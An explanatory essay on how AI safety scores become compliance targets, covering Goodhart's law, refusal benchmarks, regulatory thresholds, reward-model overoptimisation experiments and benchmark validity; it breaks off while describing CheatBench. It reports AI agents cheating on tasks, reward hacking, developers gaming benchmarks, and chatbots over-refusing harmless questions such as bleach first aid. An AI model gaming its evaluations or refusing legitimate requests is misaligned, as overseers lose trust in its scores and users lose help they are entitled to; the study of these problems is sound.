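# When one AI safety score becomes a compliance target: gaming, anchoring and better design

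## How a safety measurement becomes a target

An AI safety score is a number that represents how safe an AI system is. Most scores come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a rule for marking the answers. They tend to start in research papers, where they help researchers compare models. Regulators, standards bodies and corporate buyers then adopt them because a number is easy to compare and to write into a contract. This gives developers a reason to raise the score, and making the system safer is often not the easiest way to do that. Central banks, police forces and universities all had the same problem with their own measures in the twentieth century, and the best-known statements of it come from people who studied those institutions.

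### One number, four uses

Suppose researchers write 400 harmful requests, for things like nerve-agent recipes and phishing emails, send them to a chatbot and count the refusals. The chatbot refuses 352, so its refusal score is 88%. Several published benchmarks work in roughly the same way.

The researchers want to know how likely the chatbot is to help somebody cause serious harm. In psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, what one wants to measure is called the *construct*. The refusal score is a *metric*, a number that a stated procedure produces. It is only a *proxy* for harm, which means that it is related to the construct but is not the same thing. A chatbot could score 100% by refusing every request, including harmless ones, while another could score 0% without helping anyone cause harm, if it never refused but gave useless answers to questions about nerve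 agents. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports similar behaviour to the second case in DrugAgent, an AI agent built for scientific work, which refused 8.7% of explicitly harmful requests and gave a successful harmful answer to only 1.3%. It did neither in about nine cases out of ten.

*Validity* is the degree to which a metric supports the conclusions people draw from it about the construct, so it is a property of the conclusion more than of the number. "The chatbot refused 352 of these 400 requests" is hard to dispute, but "this chatbot is safer than that one" needs an argument. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) split the inference into the data (which requests the model refused), the claim (a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently) and the warrant that connects the two. The warrant is the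 weakest of the three. They adopt a strict theory of validity, under which a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and changes in it cause changes in the results.

In the original paper, the developer gains little from a higher score because no money depends on it. The developer learns which 48 requests got through, and a low score may be more useful for that purpose than a high one.

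Then a website ranks thirty chatbots by refusal score. Whether 88% is good now depends on how the others scored, and one extra point may move the developer above a rival and earn it press coverage. The developer can gain that point by making the chatbot safer or by training it on requests that resemble the 400 in the test. If the test requests are public, training on similar ones is much cheaper than making the chatbot safer. The refusal score has become a *target*, a metric that someone has tied to a reward, a penalty or a permission.

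Next, a hospital group announces that it will buy only chatbots that score 95% or more. This is a *threshold*, a value of the metric at which a duty, a grade or a permission changes, and it changes how the developer gains from a higher score. The developer's sales team gains nothing at 94%, the whole contract at 95%, and nothing further at 99%. The developer needs exactly 28 more refusals to reach 95%, and it has no commercial reason to prefer some refusals over others.

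Finally, a regulator makes a score of 95% a legal condition of release. Developers below 95% must now raise their scores to enter the market at all, so they are all trying at once to get the extra refusals they need.

China has gone some way towards this last use. Its national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the trade site Tech Jack Solutions, the standard requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300, and a companion rule caps refusals of legitimate questions at 5%. The committee that wrote the standard has no regulatory powers, but regulators refer to its specifications when they enforce AI rules, so a refusal rate can acquire legal weight without appearing in a statute. SESEC, a European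 project that follows Chinese standardisation, described the standard's 2024 predecessor as setting the threshold for a security assessment under China's interim measures on generative AI.

The 400 requests and the marking stayed the same while the stakes rose, but the evidence behind the score did not get any stronger. Stewart and colleagues make the same complaint about real scores, which already shape procurement guidelines and deployment decisions, although developers and users have done comparatively little work to establish what the scores measure.

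### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply as a way to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and a property boom and bust. But the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets, as he recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when authorities put pressure on it for control. The reprinted conference paper, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes Britain's own experience with the system it adopted in 1971 as "troublesome and at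 times unhappy".

Goodhart's claim is about a correlation, and it can hold even if nobody cheats. For example, among the first thirty chatbots, high refusal scores might go with few reports of misuse before anyone tries to raise the score, perhaps because careful developers happen to produce both. If a high score then becomes a condition of release, careless developers will get one too, and it will no longer be a reliable sign that a new chatbot will have few reports of misuse.

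In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second claim goes beyond Goodhart's. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some forces failed to record complaints, which made the statistic unreliable. Some also offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to a long list of unsolved break-ins. This damaged justice as well, particularly if, as seems likely, some of the confessions were false. Campbell also described private contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test and taught the pupils the answers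 to specific questions on it. The contractors defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

For the refusal score, the equivalent would be a developer that moves its safety staff from studying how people misuse the chatbot to polishing its answers to 400 prompts. This would make the score less reliable as evidence and also weaken the developer's safety work.

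The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was reworking Hoskin's claim in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less the more everyone expects them to get one. AI benchmarks can stop distinguishing models in much the same way. On three of the four refusal datasets that Stewart and colleagues examined, almost every model passed almost every item, though either honest improvement or gaming can produce that result.

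*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) similarly distinguishes the two older statements, with Campbell looking at how people exploit metrics and Goodhart at how inferences about a system fail when its rules change. Strathern's version is the bluntest, since it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and leaves out how much pressure is put on the measure. None of the three is a theorem. Goodhart called his own a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation. Campbell thought that the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively free of distortion, although it was already a regular part of political decisions, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

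### When a standard comes too early

*Premature standardisation* means fixing a metric as a common target before anyone has shown that it is valid and that other testers can reproduce it. The refusal score is ready to be a common target if people agree on what it is meant to measure, different testers get the same result, and someone has shown that it tracks harm.

Groups can appear to agree on what a safety score should measure while having different harms in mind. A security ministry, a children's charity and a publisher could all endorse "the model should refuse harmful requests" while thinking of bioweapons, grooming and pirated novels. Manheim warns that when a committee picks a metric as a compromise without resolving the underlying conflict, the metric may be incoherent, and there may be no number that tracks everyone's goal. Stewart and colleagues found a similar problem in HarmBench,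 a widely used set of harmful prompts. Across 81 AI models, a statistical model with separate dimensions for copyright requests, direct requests and requests embedded in a longer scenario predicted the results better than one with a single "refusal" dimension. They argue that the copyright items differ because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what the model memorised in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse.

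Different testers may score the same answers differently, because somebody has to decide what counts as a refusal. In that same study, two language models graded each answer on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave full marks. They acknowledge that another cut-off, or HarmBench's original scoring method, might have produced different results. Chance also affects the score. If a chatbot would refuse 94% of all such requests in the long run, and testers draw a fresh 400 each time, it will clear a 95% threshold in roughly a quarter of the draws. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a benchmark result is incomplete without evidence of agreement between graders, just as a clinical measurement is incomplete without data on the instrument.

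Showing that the score tracks harm requires an *outcome check*, which compares scores with harm or behaviour in real use. For example, it could test whether chatbots that scored 95% were involved in fewer frauds and poisonings than those that scored 80%. This is probably the hardest of the three questions to answer, because serious harm is rare and few people collect the data. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a March 2026 report by NIST, the American standards institute, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release remains underdeveloped. The essay concludes that there is little empirical basis for knowing whether tests done before release remain meaningful afterwards.

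A score that fails all three questions can still be a good description in a paper. *Measurement Without Validity* treats weak validity in academic comparisons as a matter of scientific quality, but sets a higher standard for evaluations used to justify deployment. People disagree about whether regulators should wait for good answers to all three questions before setting any numerical target, since waiting also has drawbacks.

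A standard can set a required score, such as a 95% refusal rate, or it can set how testers draw the requests, who grades the answers and what the developer must disclose, without requiring a particular result. European law leans towards the second approach. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", though *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Act gives little further guidance on what the evaluation should contain. The same paper describes US Food and Drug Administration guidance that treats evaluation as evidence for a particular claim in a particular context, with no fixed pass mark. Companies can also show compliance with the AI Act by following harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical documents. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that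 for accuracy, these standards cover how to select, measure and validate a metric and what to document, and that there is no general scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds.

A testing standard can reasonably come before a score standard because it helps produce the evidence needed to answer the three questions. If every tester draws and grades requests in the same way, their results can be compared with each other and, eventually, with records of harm. But if everyone follows a poor protocol, the results will be consistent but all misleading in the same direction.

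### Gamed, or kept too long

*Gaming* means raising a score without improving the construct it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Training a chatbot to recognise the phrasing of the 400 requests is an example. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that AI is unusually prone to gaming. A teacher must work out what a test rewards before teaching to it, whereas a training process that includes the benchmark will push a model towards whatever scores well without anyone planning it.

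A score can also fail when nobody games it. One cause of failure that Manheim lists is that people keep using a once-useful measure after it has stopped being valid for the goal. Suppose the developer earned its 95% honestly with a chatbot that only produced text, and now sells an agent that sends emails and runs code. Much of the danger now lies in what the agent does during tasks that nobody would want it to refuse. The refusal score still measures refusals accurately, but buyers who treat it as a safety score are relying on it for something it never covered. The gap may be wide in practice. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered capabilities central to a loss of human control, such as evading oversight or self-replication.

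Gaming can strengthen an institution's reasons for keeping such a number, because a gamed 97% looks like success to the office that chose the 95% rule. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation they see by those they regulate.

Fresh, secret requests make the refusal score harder to game, but they don't show a buyer how an agent behaves with access to an email account. Testing that requires a different metric, so somebody has to be able to retire the current one. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends sunset clauses, under which a benchmark lapses unless evaluators periodically revalidate it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise urges policymakers to keep a way of changing the metrics themselves, as well as their values. Raising the threshold from 95% to 98% would be easier, but it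 wouldn't test how the agent behaves with email access.

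## Why selecting on a proxy weakens it

A regulator that admits only high-scoring systems is selecting on a proxy. Some of the resulting problems are statistical and would occur even if every developer were honest, while others depend on how people react. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a metric can break its relationship with the goal.

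### Four mechanisms

The *regressional* effect comes from noise. An imperfect score is partly true safety and partly error, so anyone who picks high scores also picks errors that raise the score. For example, the chatbot with the best refusal score out of thirty is probably safer than average, but the test requests probably also happened to suit it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

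The *extremal* effect appears when selection pushes systems outside the range in which anyone has checked the relationship between the score and safety. Among ordinary chatbots, a higher refusal score may well go with less harm, but a chatbot that reaches 100% by refusing every question about poison will also refuse to tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed bleach.

In the *causal* case, the regulator's intervention changes how the metric relates to the goal. Suppose high refusal scores are a good sign only because careful developers tend to earn them. If a regulator gave every developer the same ready-made filter for the test requests, scores would rise without anyone becoming more careful.

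The *adversarial* effect requires a second party with different aims, such as a developer that wants a contract and trains its chatbot to recognise the test's phrasing. Sometimes that party already has its own goals and exploits a metric it knows the regulator will use. In other cases the regulator's reward creates the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

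These effects often occur together, but they need different remedies. Testing a chatbot on 4,000 requests instead of 400 would reduce the effect of luck on its score, but would do little about a chatbot that recognises the phrasing of the requests.

### The arithmetic of a lucky score

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Let M be a system's score, G its true safety and e the error, so that M = G + e. Assume that G and e are independent, that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that both are centred on zero, so an average system has a true safety of 0. The expected true safety of a system that scores m is then

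E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

where var stands for variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in safety.

Suppose true safety and measurement error each have a variance of 1, and a system scores 3. Its true safety and error must add up to 3, so it could have a true safety of 3 and no error, or a true safety of 0 and an error of 3. Very large values are so rare on a bell curve that two moderate values are more likely than one very large one, and the most likely split is 1.5 each. The formula gives the same estimate of true safety, 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5. If a better test cut the error variance to 0.25, the estimate for the same score would rise to 2.4.

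In this model, a buyer is still right to prefer a system that scores 4 to one that scores 3, because its expected true value is 2 rather than 1.5. But a buyer who takes the score at face value will overestimate the true value on average, and the error grows with the score, from 1.5 points at a score of 3 to 2 points at a score of 4.

Developers can also raise their scores without changing G. If every developer gains one point this way, a system that scores 3 would otherwise have scored 2, so its expected true value falls to (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The ranking of the systems stays the same, and a regulator that knew the size of the gain could subtract it. But a fixed pass mark of 3 now admits systems that would have scored 2 without the added point.

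Some developers will probably try harder than others. Suppose the gain still averages one point but varies between developers with a variance of 1, independently of how safe their systems are. The gain is then a second source of noise, and the expected true value at a score of 3 is (3 − 1) × 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.67. Subtracting the average gain no longer corrects the score, because the regulator doesn't know which developers gained more than average.

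Developers of less safe systems may also have more reason to game the test. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse normal distributions in which the gap between score and true safety is correlated with true safety. If a is the variance of true safety, b is the variance of the gap and c is the covariance between the two, then for high scores each extra point of score goes with (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) extra points of true safety. With equal variances and no covariance, this ratio is one half. If c is below −a, meaning that gaming more than cancels out the real differences in safety, the ratio is negative and a higher score is evidence of a less safe system. That can only happen if the gap varies more than true safety does.

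### When the error has a long tail

These results depend heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. For example, most refusal scores may be off by a point or two, while one chatbot's score is forty points too high because its developer trained it on leaked test requests. A buyer who shortlists the top half of thirty chatbots will include that chatbot along with fourteen others, but a buyer who picks only the top scorer may end up with that chatbot alone.

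El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the outcome depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, which describes how quickly very large errors become rare. In several of their cases, true quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. To score 100 on that scale, the best possible system would need an error of 99 and the worst an error of 100.

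If errors are normally distributed and of ordinary size, an error of 100 is so much rarer than one of 99 that a system scoring 100 is almost certainly near the top in quality. With exponential errors, each extra unit of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor, whether the score is 5 or 100, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no information about quality. Under a power law, very large errors are much more common. With the exponent of 3.5 that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots, an error of 100 is only about 3.5% less likely than one of 99, so the score barely helps distinguish the best system from the worst.

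In the power-law case, expected quality first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back towards the average of the whole pool because poor systems with huge errors crowd out good ones at the top. Strict selection is worse than moderate selection, though no worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a Goodhart effect *weak* when more selection is useless and *strong* when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a *benign* effect, in which stricter selection keeps improving the goal even though score and goal become almost uncorrelated among the top scorers. The top few systems then score so similarly that the differences between them are mostly noise, but as a group they are still better than those below.

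| Effect | What stricter selection does to true quality | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Keeps raising it | Normal quality, normal error |
| Weak | Leaves it level | Quality between 0 and 1, exponential error |
| Strong | Lowers it after a peak | Quality between 0 and 1, power-law error |

The table uses El-Mhamdi and Hoang's distinction between "weak" and "strong". Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls all the way to its minimum, so they would call the last row weak. The effect of selection depends on how heavy the error's tail is relative to the goal's. When both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers approaches 1, and selecting on the score works very well.

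All of these results assume that someone picks the highest scorers from a fixed pool of candidates. The results in the table also assume that error is independent of true quality. Without independence, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which stricter selection makes the expected value of the goal fall without limit. The rule that heavier tails are worse can also fail. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi where large errors occur with low quality, the goal drops to its minimum, and it drops faster when the error has a lighter tail.

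Selecting on a proxy can produce a poor result even when the proxy correlates well with the true goal beforehand. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommendation algorithm with a performance measure that underestimated how far past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the measure and the true goal was 0.8. The version that ranked first on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems.

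El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that a measure's error can have a long tail even when the measure itself doesn't. A refusal score, for example, can't exceed 100%. But if a system with an ordinary score is capable of causing a catastrophe, its true safety is hugely negative, so the gap between score and truth is hugely positive. They call this argument speculative because error and goal are then unlikely to be independent, and their theorems no longer apply. Still, this case seems closer to what regulators worry about in AI than the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang can solve.

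### Effort moves to the measured task

Developers also decide how to divide their staff's time, and a score can change that decision without anyone cheating. In the standard economic model, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Their opening example is the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach the basic skills on the test.

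In the simplest version there is one measured task and one unmeasured task, and the agent receives a fixed sum plus a commission on the measured result. The best commission rate is

(B₁ − s × B₂) / (1 + a term for risk)

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. The factor s, a ratio of cost terms in the original, is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The risk term is zero if the agent doesn't mind risk or the measurement is exact.

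Suppose the measured task is training a chatbot to refuse known kinds of harmful request, worth 1 per unit of effort, and the unmeasured task is looking for new kinds of misuse, worth 1.5. If each unit of refusal training takes half a unit of effort away from the search, then s = 0.5 and, ignoring risk, the best commission is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The developer should get only a quarter of what its refusal training is worth, because a stronger reward would draw too much effort away from the search. If the search were worth 3, the best commission would be −0.5, and the principal would do better to discourage refusal training. But if the two tasks help each other, so that s = −0.5, the best commission in the first example rises to 1.75, so weaker incentives are better only when the tasks compete.

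Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result about a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the contractor takes. If the job is worthless without care, and the contractor can move effort freely between care and speed, the best contract is a fixed fee, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort into speed. This holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

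A fixed fee works only if the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to some limit without extra pay, which is plausible for teachers. For AI companies, this is the assumption that most needs checking. A company that cares about safety for its own reasons, or fears lawsuits, may do valuable unmeasured work that a strong target would displace. If a company would do nothing without the target, weakening the target loses measured work without gaining any unmeasured work.

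Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence for their model from research on electronics firms, which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. The model predicts this pattern, along with lower commissions for the employed staff. They also suggest remedies other than weaker incentive pay, such as separating easily measured tasks from the rest and assigning them to different jobs. An AI developer could similarly make different people responsible for searching for new misuse and for the refusal score.

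The model fits regulation only loosely. In the model, the principal pays in proportion to the measured result, whereas under a legal threshold firms get the whole reward for reaching a single point, so they tend to cluster there.

### Experiments with reward models

AI developers face a version of the proxy problem when they train chatbots on human preferences. They commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to build a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like a given answer. They then adjust the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. The score is a proxy for human approval, and optimising for it too much can make the answers worse.

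Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

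They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's marks gradually change the chatbot itself. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by how far the chatbot's answers had moved from their original distribution, using a statistical quantity called KL divergence. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed these curves:

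- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then declines, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. The researchers proposed this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

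Gold scores were higher and declined less when proxies were larger or had more training data, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Overoptimisation was not noticeably worse with larger chatbots. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance.

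Gao and colleagues relate the curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. Independent normal noise would slow the rise of the gold score but could never make it fall, so something else must cause the decline. They attribute it mainly to the extremal effect. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They do not expect the experiment to capture adversarial effects, because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

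Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger successor to the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that law held exactly, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise the best achievable gain by only about 41%. Their theory also implies that the sensible amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the data, and that going further risks overoptimising.

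For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so it is more certain that the gains grow slowly than that they follow this exact curve. The gold score again came from a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a chatbot. They list human preferences and actual training as future work.

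Other work makes it less likely that the decline was specific to one method. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar deterioration in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that if a reward model's error has a light tail, relaxing the limit on how far a chatbot may move from its original behaviour can make it arbitrarily useful. If the tail is heavy, the chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

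### What the theory leaves open

Not every target fails. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every answer's quality by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one never does systematic harm. The paper also describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A target can also fail without making anything worse. In another case the paper reports, a changed prompt raised a score for the quality of a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

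Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. Since the error can grow in every direction that the proxy leaves out, they consider a strong Goodhart effect a plausible default and want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. They concede that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that it isn't heavy for the reward models they tested.

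The theory is even less useful for predicting how soon a target will fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, under which a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal becomes risky for selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is the top 49%. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the rule would put the danger at about the top 1 in 256, but harm began only at about 1 in 4 million. Even the curves of Gao and colleagues don't carry over from one optimisation method to another, because reinforcement learning changes a chatbot much more than best-of-n does for the same gain.

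Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had a gold score for every answer. A regulator has only the proxy, which rises both before and after the peak. It would need records of actual harm to tell whether a stricter threshold still makes the admitted systems safer.

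## What current AI safety scores measure

Before turning a score into a rule, a regulator would want to know whether it measures safety, even when nobody is gaming it. Several research groups have reviewed hundreds of published benchmarks to find out. Others have built public rankings of how often AI models cheat, or how easily attackers get past their safeguards. Some differences between models are very large, but the results also depend heavily on how the testers set up and marked the test.

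### What 210 benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and classifies each by the risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how it connects its results to the real world. It classifies the risks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

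By this count, 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test only for known risks that their designers defined in advance, for instance with a fixed list of *jailbreaks* (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk, for example by altering a prompt repeatedly until it works. Five test for problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers mostly ignore, such as models' tendency to do worse on data unlike their training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody foresaw.

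A test of known jailbreaks can measure resistance to known jailbreaks very well, so the 81% is not a failure rate. But only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly describe what they don't cover.

Most of the benchmarks also don't measure how severe a failure is. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, so a chatbot that writes an insult can lose as many marks as one that explains how to make a nerve agent. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those cite earlier research, industry standards or usage policies to justify the levels. The rest rely on the authors' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues also object to calling a pass rate a "probability" of unsafe behaviour. In safety engineering, the probability of a failure accounts for uncertainty and the conditions of use, whereas an 88% refusal rate on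 400 requests only describes the responses to those requests.

Fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system, according to a finding cited in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses misinformation to show why this matters. A benchmark of factual accuracy checks only a model's answers. Testers need experiments with people to learn whether anyone believes a false answer, and they have to study the wider system to learn how far it spreads.

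Doubts about what benchmarks measure extend beyond AI safety. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues examined 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to see whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. They warn that when a task is only weakly linked to what it stands for, without anyone noticing, it can misdirect research and leave policy without solid evidence. They offer a checklist for benchmark designers.

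### From refusals to exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a simple way to bring a refusal rate closer to real use. They multiply the share of test requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that fall into the same category:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For example, about 7,900 in every million WildChat queries concern violence or extremism, and the model failed to refuse 19.4% of test requests on that subject. The formula gives 7,900 × 0.194, or roughly 1,530 unrefused queries per million.

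The published table has a much higher figure for violence, about 1.15 × 10⁻², or 11,500 per million. Its figure for sexual content is much too low given the inputs next to it.

| Category | Refusal rate | Queries per million | Published exposure per million | Exposure from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | about 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | about 70 | 69 |
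| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | about 11,500 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | about 1,200 | about 9,000 |

Both published figures are correct if the prevalences for violence and sexual content are swapped, so either the table lists them in the wrong rows or the calculation mixed them up. The mistake changes which category looks worst, but it doesn't affect the main point that exposure varies far more than failure rates do. Across the four categories, failure rates differ by a factor of about nine and exposure by a factor of about 800, mostly because people ask about some subjects far more often than others.

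The formula assumes that the test requests are typical of what users ask in each category, but benchmark authors often write requests that are blunter or more devious than real ones. It also assumes that prevalence is fixed, although people who want harmful help may move to whichever chatbot is known for giving it.

The formula also leaves out severity. Suppose one query in ten million asks for help with a nerve agent, and a chatbot answers every such query. Its exposure is 0.1 per million, about a hundredth of the figure for self-harm in the table, yet a single useful answer could contribute to many deaths. Yu and colleagues recommend combining likelihood with severity, but by their count, few benchmarks have a defensible severity scale.

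### Safety or general capability

Another way to check a score is to compare it with other scores. If two tests are meant to measure the same thing, their results should agree, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. A test's results should also differ from those of tests meant to measure something else, which is called *discriminant validity*. Donald Campbell, who later formulated Campbell's law, set out both checks with Donald Fiske in 1959. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them to 56 AI benchmarks.

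*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested how closely safety benchmark scores track general capability. It combined each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single "capabilities score", then measured how strongly each safety score correlated, across models, with that score and with the computing power used in training. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability.

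Scores for alignment, truthfulness and the supervision of advanced models rose with capability, as did scores for *static* robustness, which testers measure with difficult inputs written in advance. Correlations with capability were relatively low for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and *dynamic* robustness, where the attack adapts to the model. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the risk of helping to build weapons, both of which had significant negative correlations with capability.

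A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is bad, since a model that knows more may say fewer false things. But a developer could raise its truthfulness score just by training a bigger model, and a regulator who rewarded the score would mostly be rewarding size. The paper "Safetywashing" uses that word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

These correlations come from models that are now more than two years old and may have changed, but a later result on adaptive attacks is consistent with them. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. He attributed the improvements in safety to engineering effort.

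### Two measures of cheating

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released *CheatBench*, a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It gives agents difficult tasks in ten categories, such as proving an open conjecture or winning a game of Go. The wording makes clear that the agent should do the work itself, but the testers plant a clue to forbidden help. In one task, the agent has to use visual clues to work out where somebody took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the metadata is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails.

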